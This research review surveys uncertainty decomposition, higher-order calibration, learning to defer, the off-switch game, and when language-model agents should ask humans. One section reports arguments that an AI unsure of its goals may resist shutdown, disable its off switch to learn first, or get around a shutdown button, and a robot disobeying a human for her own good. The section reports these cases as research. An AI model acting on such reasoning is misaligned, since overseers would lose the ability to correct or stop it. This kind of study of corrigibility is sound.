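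Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the idea to any number of answers, k. A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if each mixture of probabilities it reports exactly matches the mixture of true probabilities among the inputs given that report. In their example, a model predicts whether a scan shows a bone that needs a cast. If it reports "certainly 50%", every scan given that report should be truly ambiguous. If it reports "0 or 100%, equally likely", half the scans should clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan separates the two cases, because the doctors will often disagree about ambiguous scans and never about clear ones.

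They prove that under higher-order calibration, the aleatoric part of the standard decomposition equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all inputs with the same report. The epistemic part equals the average divergence of those inputs' true distributions from their mean. This gives the standard formula a meaning that doesn't depend on a prior or on a correct set of candidate models. Researchers can also use higher-order calibration to check an existing ensemble, which is the kind of outside check that Young's theorems imply is needed.

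Calibration on k answers per input gives the first k moments of the mixture. Two answers are enough to measure uncertainty by variance, but measuring it by entropy takes more. In a test on CIFAR-10H, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving well beyond two answers per image. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, and people recognised them easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly poor pictures on which annotators disagreed. A person could therefore help far more with the first group than with the second.

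The data requirements grow quickly. For a yes-or-no question, the proof requires about 1,000 pairs in each group of inputs to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability. With ten possible labels and ten answers per input, it requires about 13 million sets of answers in each group. These are worst-case figures, but a language model has far more than ten possible answers.

### A calibration test that needs only one answer

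*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of epistemic uncertainty for yes-or-no predictions that uses ordinary data with one label per input. The test groups inputs that receive the same second-order report, rather than just the same average forecast. A model is *epistemically calibrated* if the frequency of yes in each group matches the report's average. Suppose an ensemble's average forecast is 70% for many cases, but the answer is yes 80% of the time when its members agree and 60% when they disagree. Hoarau's test would detect this mismatch, which an ordinary calibration test could miss.

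Hoarau describes the test as checking whether the reported variance matches the members' actual squared error. But for any group,

average squared error of the members = their variance + (average forecast − observed frequency)²

The two sides match whenever the average forecast is right, however large the variance is. For a bag of fair coins, a model passes if all its members forecast 50%. It also passes if half of them forecast 0% and half forecast 100%, even though the epistemic uncertainty it reports is then as wrong as it could be. The test therefore can't establish that a model reports the right amount of epistemic uncertainty, and Bengs and colleagues' argument explains why this would be hard to establish with a test on single answers.

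Hoarau also proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its report adds no information about the outcome beyond the average forecast. The paper calls this an impossibility theorem. Two cases with a 70% forecast are equally likely to turn out yes, even if the members agree on one and disagree on the other. An agent whose only goal is to hand over its likely mistakes would therefore gain nothing from the epistemic figure, though it could still use the figure to decide where more information would help.

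In experiments on CIFAR-10, dropout and a closely related method did best by Hoarau's measure, and random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst. The differences show how reliable each method's average forecast is across its reports.

### A larger model as the answer key

Text seldom comes with several independent continuations of the same passage. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a larger model to classify a small model's uncertainty. If the small model is unsure of the next word, its uncertainty is labelled epistemic when the large model is nearly certain and aleatoric when the large model is also unsure. Uncertainty about the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" should be labelled epistemic, and uncertainty about the word after "Vänern is" should be labelled aleatoric.

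They then trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations alone. The models were versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the text came from Wikipedia articles written after their training. A linear probe ranked an epistemic case above an aleatoric one 94% of the time, compared with 54% when using the small model's entropy. Without further training, the same probe scored 82% on code and 88% on posts from question-and-answer forums. With a smaller pair of models from another family, the score on code was only 67%.

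The high scores come from an easier task than an agent would face. The test included only two kinds of words, in equal numbers: those on which the large model was almost certain, and those on which it was about as unsure as the small one. When the researchers put the intermediate cases back, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%. In a blog post on the work, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues say that on realistic data the probes still miss too many epistemic cases to be a practical tool.

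A second method, similar to iterative prompting, uses a large model only to check the results. It adds one of the small model's own guesses to the prompt, as if it came from an earlier document, and measures how certain the model then becomes. This scored 71% with the same LLaMA models but was close to chance with the other family, whose models tended to repeat the guess whatever the question. Pair training addresses this weakness because the first answer in training is evidence about the second, and the loss rewards the model for using the first answer only as far as it helps predict the second.

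The large model is also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. When it lacks the same fact as the small model, the method mislabels the small model's uncertainty as aleatoric, and an agent relying on that label wouldn't ask for help. When the large model is confident in a wrong answer, the method labels the small model's uncertainty epistemic, which happens to be useful, but the method treats the wrong answer as known.

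### What the two answers must share

How a designer collects the pairs determines what counts as epistemic. In the frozen-lake experiment, both demonstrations had the same unsafe patch, so one path gave information about the other and the model's doubt counted as epistemic. If the patch had moved between demonstrations, the same doubt would have counted as aleatoric. The question about the first Harry Potter film works the same way. The uncertainty is epistemic if both answers suit the same user, because the first reveals which country the user means, but aleatoric if the answers suit two users with different countries in mind. A designer who wants an assistant to ask about unclear requests therefore needs pairs in which the user's intention stays the same.

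Training on pairs could also restore the disagreement that ensembles lost in Young's noisy two-button example, where the right button shows 1 on either 90% or 10% of presses, depending on the box. Two presses of the right button on the same box would match 82% of the time, and a network trained on pairs could learn this. But the training data would have to include two presses of the right button on the same box, since pairs from the left button would not help.

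For many questions, it's impossible to get a second answer. For example, nobody can rerun a patient's illness to see whether the outcome would be the same. Where two answers do exist, they may not be independent, since annotators share training and text is copied between web pages. Suppose a question is truly a coin flip, but the second person copies the first person's answer 20% of the time. Both then say yes 30% of the time instead of 25%, so V is 0.05 when it should be zero, and the model looks more ignorant than it is.

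Even with ideal data, the guarantees hold on average over the inputs that a model treats alike. If half the scans in such a group are ambiguous and the rest are clear, the model's report describes the group as a whole and is wrong about every scan in it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how people misread a similar guarantee. Conformal prediction produces sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%, on average over many cases, but some applied papers wrongly call the result "personalized".

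The average also applies only if new inputs come from the same mix as the training inputs. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues leave detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work, though a cautious agent most needs to defer on those inputs.

The methods also measure something narrower than Bengs and colleagues had in mind. Pairs of answers show what a model misses by treating different inputs alike, but not how unsure a learner should be about one particular coin after a few tosses, because that coin has only one true bias and so no variance to measure. *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, similarly objects that calibrated forecasts can still fail to summarize faithfully what is currently known.

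### Tests on large language models

No published study appears to have tested pair training or higher-order calibration on a current large language model. Johnson and colleagues' largest model had 85 million parameters. They expect the method to scale and suggest collecting pairs only for fine-tuning, but they leave larger models to future work. The work on probes comes closest, with reference models of up to 65 billion parameters, but those models date from 2023.

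Recent work trains language models on signals other than repeated independent answers. *SAGE* (2026) teaches a model to state its uncertainty in words, using targets computed from groups of its own sampled answers. Those samples reveal only the model's predictive distribution, so they can't replace independent answers from the world. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to state the probability that their answer is wrong, which is total uncertainty. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt models for second-order uncertainty but don't train them on repeated answers.

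A larger model is a cheaper source of repeated answers. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that a developer training a small model to copy a large one can ask the large one the same question as often as needed. The small model could then learn where it falls short of the large one and hand those cases over to it. But if the large model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, a small model that has learned to repeat that answer would report no epistemic uncertainty.

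## When handing over a decision improves the outcome

To decide whether to hand a decision to a human, an agent needs to know what the human knows, what she can do, and how bad a mistake would be, even if it can measure its own epistemic uncertainty perfectly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this choice that never separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

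### The value of asking

A robot is considering an action whose worth to a human is U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for her, but only she knows U.

Deciding alone, the robot will act if the action's average worth is positive, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits, the human will allow the action only when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The difference is

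value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Without asking, the robot would act, for an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If it asks first, the human stops the bad action, so the expected value is 60% of 10, or 6. The value of asking is therefore 4, which comes from avoiding a loss of 10 in 40% of cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the value of asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. That value can still be tiny. If the chance of −10 is only 1%, asking is worth 0.1, and a small loss from interrupting the human would outweigh it. If the 1% chance is of −500 instead, asking is worth 5, although the entropy is 0.08 bits in both cases.

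If a human is as unsure as the robot, she will let it act because the odds favour acting. The expected value is 2 whether or not the robot asks her, so asking gains nothing. Asking also gains nothing if a coin tossed after the decision will settle whether the action is worth +10 or −10, because nobody can know the result in time.

Real people also make mistakes. Each wrong decision in this example costs 10, whether it allows a bad action or blocks a good one, so

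gain from handing over = 10 × (chance the human is right − chance the robot is right)

Suppose a robot is right 60% of the time. Handing over to a human who is right 90% of the time gains 3 correct decisions in every 10, but handing over to one who flips a coin loses 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

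Asking for advice is safer than handing over the decision, because the robot can ignore bad advice and lose only the time and effort spent asking. However, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that extra information can do harm in games where the agent's choice changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

### When the human sees what the agent can't

Suppose a warehouse robot has a million records of lifting loads like the one in front of it, and 60% of the lifts went well. All its candidate models now predict a 60% chance of success, and more records won't change that. The outcome depends on whether a bracket behind the shelf is cracked, which the robot's sensors can't detect. Given what the robot can observe, its uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, but a human standing behind the shelf can see the bracket. If a good lift is worth +10, a bad one −10, and no lift 0, asking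 her first raises the expected value from 2 to 6.

The table compares this case with three others. Where the candidate models disagree, one model with 60% of the weight assigns probability 1 to the action being worth +10, and the other, with 40%, assigns probability 1 to it being worth −10.

| Why the robot is at 60% | Whom it can ask | Mutual information (bits) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
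| A coin tossed after the decision | Anyone | 0 | 0 |
| A cracked bracket its sensors can't detect | Someone who can see it | 0 | 4 |
| Its candidate models disagree | Someone who knows which is right | 0.97 | 4 |
| Its candidate models disagree | Someone who doesn't know | 0.97 | 0 |

Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, can therefore be zero when asking is worthwhile and high when asking is useless. Total entropy doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it is 0.97 bits in every row. The value of asking depends on whether the person knows something about U that the robot doesn't, and the robot's own forecasts don't show whether this is so.

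*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) tests a simulated robot in a situation like the one with the bracket. The robot crosses a grid but sees only the 5-by-5 patch around it, and some places look identical. An expert who sees the whole grid can tell it which way to go. The robot calls the expert when its future reward varies a lot, whatever the cause, so it uses total uncertainty. Although it had never called the expert before, it used a limited number of calls at least as well as a robot that had practised with thousands of expert calls during training.

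In another of their tests, the robot knows exactly where it is, but the floor is slippery and the robot often moves in a random direction. The expert's moves never slip. The robot's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, and the expert has no information about where the robot would slip, but calling the expert still helps because the expert has better control. The same would be true of a coin toss if the person on call could place the coin heads up.

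### Comparing the agent with the expert

The reject option, as Chow published it in 1970, doesn't depend on who will take over. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes its confidence threshold as 1 − λ, where λ is a fixed penalty for declining. A robot that is 60% sure would decline in all four rows of the table whenever λ is below 0.4.

*Learning to defer* replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well the expert would do. The program should defer if

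its own expected loss > the expert's expected loss + the cost of asking

In the table, the robot's expected loss compared with a perfect choice is 4. The expert's is 0 if she knows U and 4 if she doesn't. Under the rule, the robot should therefore defer in the two middle rows, provided asking itself adds a loss of less than 4, and never in the other two.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when answers are scored only as right or wrong and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best program defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as it is. They train the program on examples that record the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. Deferring is an extra option that counts as correct whenever the expert was correct, so the program can learn where the expert does well without learning what information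 she has. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that an expert with extra information may outperform even the best possible classifier that lacks it.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds the same rule to an already trained classifier. But Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier separately can waste its abilities. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can separate answers only with a straight line. A line fitted to both groups may work for neither, so the classifier should concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Which gaps in the classifier's knowledge are worth filling therefore depends on which expert is available.

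A program can also do well at declining cases without detecting missing knowledge. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), on robots that act on images and instructions, points out that declining inherently ambiguous inputs also reduces errors on the rest. A low error rate on the remaining cases is therefore weak evidence that an "epistemic" measure detects missing knowledge.

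Nor does predicting failure accurately mean that stepping in will help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) supposes that intervening rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded. If p is the chance of failure, intervening helps when

p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention rescues 30% of the tasks that would have failed and spoils 10% of those that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 25%. If it rescues 10% and spoils 30%, the chance of failure must be above 75%. The paper recommends measuring both rates on 50 to 100 tasks before turning the intervention on.

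The benefit of handing over a decision also depends on timing. Two runs of an agent may be equally likely to fail, but a brief question could prevent one from failing, while the other has already taken an irreversible step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* concludes that an agent may need to estimate the benefit of each possible intervention as well as its own risk of failure.

### When each side knows something

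In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has found is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

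| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

An assistant that never asks earns 0.5 on average. If it always asks, the user can't tell which code it has, so her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1. Under the best plan, which earns 1.75, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, so the user can infer from the question that the code is modern. If the assistant could tell her directly which code it has, they would earn 2.

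Whichever code it finds, the assistant has one bit of uncertainty about the version, but it should ask only when the code is modern. Garber and colleagues prove that a side that knows everything the other knows can make the decision alone with no loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less often.

To improve the outcome, a question also has to change what the human does. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. A quick lift would lose the operator 840 on average, but would gain her 430 if the shelf were sound. She can't see the damage and thinks there is a 30% chance of it, so she expects to gain 49 and would approve the lift if asked. The robot can only go ahead or ask, and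 asking carries a penalty of 100. It expects her to approve, so it goes ahead without asking and the shelf collapses.

If the operator took the question as a warning, she would stop the lift. The robot would then have reason to ask, even if it thought there was only a 50% chance that she had these preferences. Before anyone knows the state of the shelf, asking in this way has an expected gain of 96. The robot has no doubt about the shelf, so a measure of its uncertainty about the physical world would never prompt it to ask.

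### Delegating to an AI with uncertain values

A human deciding whether to delegate to an AI has to make the same comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers a human who is unsure how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which options it has that she lacks.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can look in another box first, which rules out one of the three values. If Bob shared her values, delegating to him would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which. Delegating then gives her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

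They also show that delegating can be worthwhile even if Bob knows no more than Alice. If Alice can choose from only three boxes, while Bob can choose from those and two better ones, she can do better by letting him decide.

Delegating every possible decision requires much more than delegating one. If Alice and Bob share values, Alice must trust Bob's estimates completely, meaning that if she learned he expected some quantity to be at least 5, she would expect at least 5 too. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that Bob must also share every clear preference Alice would have after learning his beliefs and values. To delegate a single kind of decision, she can accept some difference in values if his knowledge or options are good enough.

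An agent that decides for itself when to defer can't fully check whether deferring would improve the outcome. It can compare its knowledge with the human's, but if its values are wrong, it will judge the gain from deferring by the wrong standard.

### Does deference fade as the agent learns?

The gain from handing over a decision shrinks as the agent improves. If the robot in the main example becomes 95% likely to be right, handing the decision to a human who is right 90% of the time loses 0.5 instead of gaining 3.

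Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved a similar result for a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders. If its model of her is correct, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. The best robot will itself always obey only if she never makes mistakes. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned her preferences, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones, which is an improvement if its model is right.

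*Problem of fully updated deference*, from MIRI, the institute associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an AI unsure of its goals may still have a reason to resist being shut down. Designers might hope that such an AI would accept shutdown because humans know something about those goals that it doesn't. But the AI may foresee that it could do better by staying on, learning the goals by observing people, and then pursuing them itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument as a reply to the research group led by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game.

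Suppose the robot in the main example can learn U from the human's past behaviour. It can then earn 6 without waiting for her permission, so the value of asking falls from 4 to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

Designers can't easily fix this by making the robot unable to learn from people. It defers to people only because it thinks their choices reflect what is good, which means it can learn from those choices. If nothing could ever resolve its uncertainty, it would act as though the average of its possible goals were a single fixed goal.

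A reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that the real fault is a bad prior, because the AI in the original example gives zero probability to the humans' true goals. If the true goals were among its candidates and its other beliefs were accurate, it would resist shutdown only when staying on was better for the humans. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano accepts that the AI needs a method of learning values that eventually gives the right answer. But he says many researchers want an AI that accepts correction because they don't expect to find such a method, and uncertainty about goals doesn't let them avoid that problem. He adds that someone could still be optimistic if the AI will take a long time to learn all it can.

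Both sides therefore agree that the outcome depends on whether the AI's candidates include the truth. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only of the colour, so it might ask about that, but it has no reason to ask whether anyone wants the paperclips.

In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), an AI can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which it is. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the AI sees the −50 as +54. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with the bad outcome, the AI takes the risky option whatever the human says. Those cases reduce the expected value by 2.5, and the others can add at most 1.9, so the total is negative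 no matter what the human does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it.

If the designers instead force the AI to obey the button, the human can order the safe option and shut the AI down if it disobeys. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will get around the button if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove.

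A misspecified agent can go wrong in the same way without a programming error. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is worth +10, but the evidence supports only 50%. It calculates that asking someone who knows U is worth 0.1, when it is really worth 5. No trigger based on the robot's own beliefs would expose this error, whether it used mutual information or the value of asking. Learning to defer compares the program's answers with the right ones, so it offers some protection, but only on cases like those in its training data.

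Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, whereas one with irrelevant extra features obeys more. They suggest giving robots models with too many features rather than too few. Other researchers produce deference without relying on uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent learns from rewards when to ask a human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives safety its own reward terms, which always take priority over the task. An agent built that way would have a reason to accept shutdown even after it had nothing left to learn from people.

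### Risks that are the human's to accept

Suppose the coin tossed after the decision will determine whether the human adds 10 to her savings or loses 10 from them. She and the robot agree on the odds, so neither can tell the other anything new about the coin. Asking her therefore has zero value, and the robot should gamble because the bet is worth 2 on average. Most people would still say the choice is hers.

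Part of the explanation may be that she does have something to teach the robot. If a loss hurts her twice as much as an equal gain pleases her, the bet is worth −2 to her, and she should refuse it. If the robot thinks this is 50% likely, asking her is worth 1. The uncertainty that matters is then about her attitude to the risk, and a measure of uncertainty about the coin would miss it. Tong's warehouse robot similarly doesn't know how its operator weighs safety against speed.

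Even if the robot can predict her answer, asking gives her control over what happens to her, which she may value for its own sake or have a right to. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will agree to an operation must still ask. The off-switch game leaves this out because it counts only how well the chosen action turns out. Milli and colleagues' best robot would even disobey a human for her own good.

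A designer could include the entitlement by adding a penalty for acting without permission. With a penalty of 3, gambling without asking is worth −1 and asking first is worth 2. But a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty. Alternatively, a rule could require consent for certain actions, whatever the benefit. Reward terms with absolute priority, like those in *Core Safety Values*, could in principle express such a rule, but someone would still have to choose the actions it covers.

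These reasons to ask depend on how large the risk is and who bears it, not on whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. A robot that asked only when its uncertainty was epistemic would therefore miss them when the odds are known. A person can accept a risk to her own savings but not to a neighbour's, and a child may not be able to accept either. A person may also agree in advance to small gambles of a certain kind, so that the robot needn't interrupt her before each one.

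### Defining "epistemic" by what the human could resolve

A defender of the distinction could reply that these examples use the wrong definition, and that epistemic uncertainty should mean uncertainty that the particular human on call could resolve. This narrows Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition to a single source of information. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which uncertainty about a student's later answers is epistemic if further answers from that student would reduce it.

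The measure would be the one Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use for clarifying questions, applied to U and the human's answer. It is 0.97 bits for the person who can see the cracked bracket, even though the robot's models all agree. It is zero for the person who doesn't know which model is right, and for anyone asked about a coin that hasn't been tossed yet. Unlike the standard definition, the new one therefore separates the rows of the table correctly.

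One drawback is that the label no longer describes the agent. The same doubt about a shelf would be epistemic while an engineer is on duty and aleatoric after the engineer goes home. An ensemble or a set of sampled answers can't show how much of the doubt is epistemic, because that depends on what the human knows. Designers would need records of the human's decisions, much like those that learning to defer requires. They would also have to give up the label's link with training data, which is why many researchers adopted the word "epistemic".

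As with the two delivery robots and the closed bridge, a number in bits also wouldn't measure what the decision is worth. If the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth +2, the human could resolve the same 0.97 bits as in the main example, but asking her gains nothing because the robot should act in either case. Designers therefore also need the payoffs. With those and a model of the human's answers, they can directly calculate the value of asking.

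The definition does give a guarantee in one direction. If the human's answer carries no information about U, her advice can't improve the choice between acting and stopping, so the agent needn't ask for it. The agent may still have to call her because she can do something it can't, or because she has the right to refuse the risk.

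## Uncertainty as a trigger for questions and human review in language-model agents

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps to book a trip or repair a program, and it could ask for help at any of them. At each step, the model reads the task, the record so far and the latest output from its tools, then proposes an action such as running a command. A trigger is a check that runs before the proposed action. It scores the step, compares the score with a threshold, and either allows the action or does something else, such as asking the user, running a search, calling a reviewer or refusing.

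Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes a trigger that needs only a change to the prompt. Before acting, the agent rates how incomplete the user's request is on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero means the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 means at least one detail is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then proposes an action and separately rates its confidence in it. If the request score is 0.5 or more, the agent asks the user instead of acting. Both scores stay in the agent's record so that it can use them in later steps.

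Other triggers use a single score for all kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* computes a score at each step and has the agent try again when its confidence is low. This lowered average uncertainty over a run by 6–20% across three models and improved task success. Because the score measures total uncertainty, it can prompt another attempt but can't show whom the agent should ask.

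Scores for single steps also don't combine into a score for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a task with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 25%. But the score for each step would also be correct if both steps succeeded whenever the same coin landed heads, in which case the task would succeed 50% of the time, or if one succeeded on heads and the other on tails, in which case it would never succeed. A designer who cares about the finished task therefore has to score the whole task, for example by asking the agent at every step how likely the final result is to be right.

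The same paper tested this with an agent, built on the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B, that answered 300 questions by looking up articles. At each of 954 steps, the agent stated its probability of final success, which is also a measure of total uncertainty. These probabilities ranked a step from a successful run above one from a failed run 59% of the time, compared with 56% for a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. They were also off by 12.5 percentage points on average, against 4.6 for the baseline. Recalibrating them on other runs cut that error to 2.8 points but did not change the ranking, which is what a trigger with a fixed review budget depends on. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline.

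### Sending each doubt to whoever can settle it

An agent told to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because the user gave no size, or because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts. Matsnev points out that a single score can't separate these cases, although only the first calls for asking the user. A web search won't reveal the user's size. Conversely, a user who wants a program repaired may not know which library version introduced the fault, so asking wastes their time when the documentation has the answer.

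*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* sorts an agent's doubts into five sources and matches each with a response.

| What the agent is unsure about | Label | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| What the user means | Aleatoric | Ask the user |
| A fact the model lacks | Epistemic | Look it up, or defer to someone who knows |
| Whether a tool's output is right | Tool or environment | Repeat the query or check another source |
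| Whether an earlier mistake has spread | Accumulated | Make a new plan or undo the steps |
| Whether another agent's claim is sound | Between agents | Weigh the claims and keep dissenting views |

A designer could delete the middle column without losing anything, because the responses depend on who or what holds the missing information. Three of the five sources don't fit the two-way split anyway. Sorting of this kind requires only a rough judgement about the cause of the doubt, not an estimate of mutual information, and designers can check that judgement against labelled examples.

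Matsnev tested the request score on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. A shopping request might omit the colour, or a household instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full version. Each agent's grade combined how many of its questions were necessary with how many of the incomplete tasks it asked about. On household tasks, the average grade across five models was 73% higher with the separate request score than when agents were prompted only for confidence, and 36% higher than when past confidence was also kept in the record.

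The extra questions in the prompt slightly lowered average task success across five benchmarks, from 28.6% with the plain confidence prompt to 27.0% with the request score. In runs that failed only with the longer prompt, Matsnev found that agents devoted much of their reasoning to whether the request was complete and little to the action.

The same threshold also led different models to ask questions at very different rates. At 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked questions on 4% of the incomplete household tasks, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did so on 98%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raised GPT-5.1's share to 62%. DeepSeek's share stayed the same, but the proportion of its questions that were necessary fell from 80% to 55%. A designer who swaps one model for another therefore has to set the threshold again.

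Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the old label but do the opposite of what the safety proposals recommend. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, they present a system for answering medical questions that asks the user for details when *aleatoric* uncertainty is high. For example, a user might ask whether they can take ibuprofen for pain but not mention their age or symptoms. Liu and colleagues define this uncertainty as irreducible, yet their system asks a question in order to reduce it.

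The system's trigger is a learned detector of ambiguity, and it never splits uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets to make them vaguer, incomplete or mildly contradictory. They then trained a linear probe on a model's internal activations to tell the original questions from the rewritten ones. The probe needs no repeated sampling, which would be slow and, as earlier sections described, often fails on ambiguous questions.

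Across four open models, asking first improved answer accuracy by an average of 9.48% over the baselines. Human checkers agreed more than 95% of the time that the rewritten questions were fluent, ambiguous and still on the same topic. That doesn't establish that patients write this way, and the probe may have learned some habits of the model that rewrote the questions. The probe also wasn't trained to detect clear questions about diseases the answering model knows little about, so a complete system would need a second trigger for those.

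Some agents have to recognise several kinds of trouble at once. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. Some show a normal screen. In the others, the instruction lacks information, several choices would be acceptable, the next action is sensitive, or something has gone wrong with the device. Existing models classified between 47% and 61% of the test screens correctly, compared with 80% for an agent that Wu and colleagues trained for the task.

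The training also improved what the agent did next. When information was missing, it took the right step 73% of the time, compared with 21% for the best untrained models. On normal screens it scored 70%, slightly below the best untrained model's 72%. The test set was small, and the reported percentages are consistent with only 14 screens lacking information, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The agent learned when to ask from labelled situations, without any measure of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

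### When coding agents ask

Software repair is a convenient way to test whether agents ask for missing information, because researchers can remove details from a bug report and then run the program's tests to see whether the repair works. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) does this with 500 real reports. The agent sees only a summary, but it can question another model that plays the user and has the full report. The agents never asked anything unless their prompt explicitly told them to, so in this setting one cannot tell from the absence of a question whether the agent had the information it needed.

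In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents, one that watches the record for missing information and one that edits the code. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (Vaughan, 2026), a summary for programmers, gives the comparison figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Setup | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete report, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
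| Incomplete report, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete report, separate agent to spot what is missing | 69.4% |
| Full report | 70.4% |

The pair of agents recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the missing details. They asked questions on 69% of tasks, about three each time. They resolved 76.9% of the tasks where they didn't ask, almost the same as the 77.6% that the version without questions achieved, so they had mostly been right not to ask. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked on 87% of tasks, with nearly nine questions each time, but resolved the same 69.4% overall.

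Timing may explain part of the gain. According to Vaughan, the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run, when it might already have built on a wrong guess, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages. Edwards and Schuster's trigger is a language model's judgement that the instructions lack something, so it sorts uncertainty by source without computing either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

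A simulated user makes asking look better than it would be in practice. In *Ambig-SWE*, the model playing the user knows which files need changing, which many real users would not. Scale AI reports less encouraging results. Agents with full information solved 80–90% of its problems within three attempts, while agents with partial information and a tool for asking a human solved only about 30%. The agents often failed to recognise that they needed the tool.

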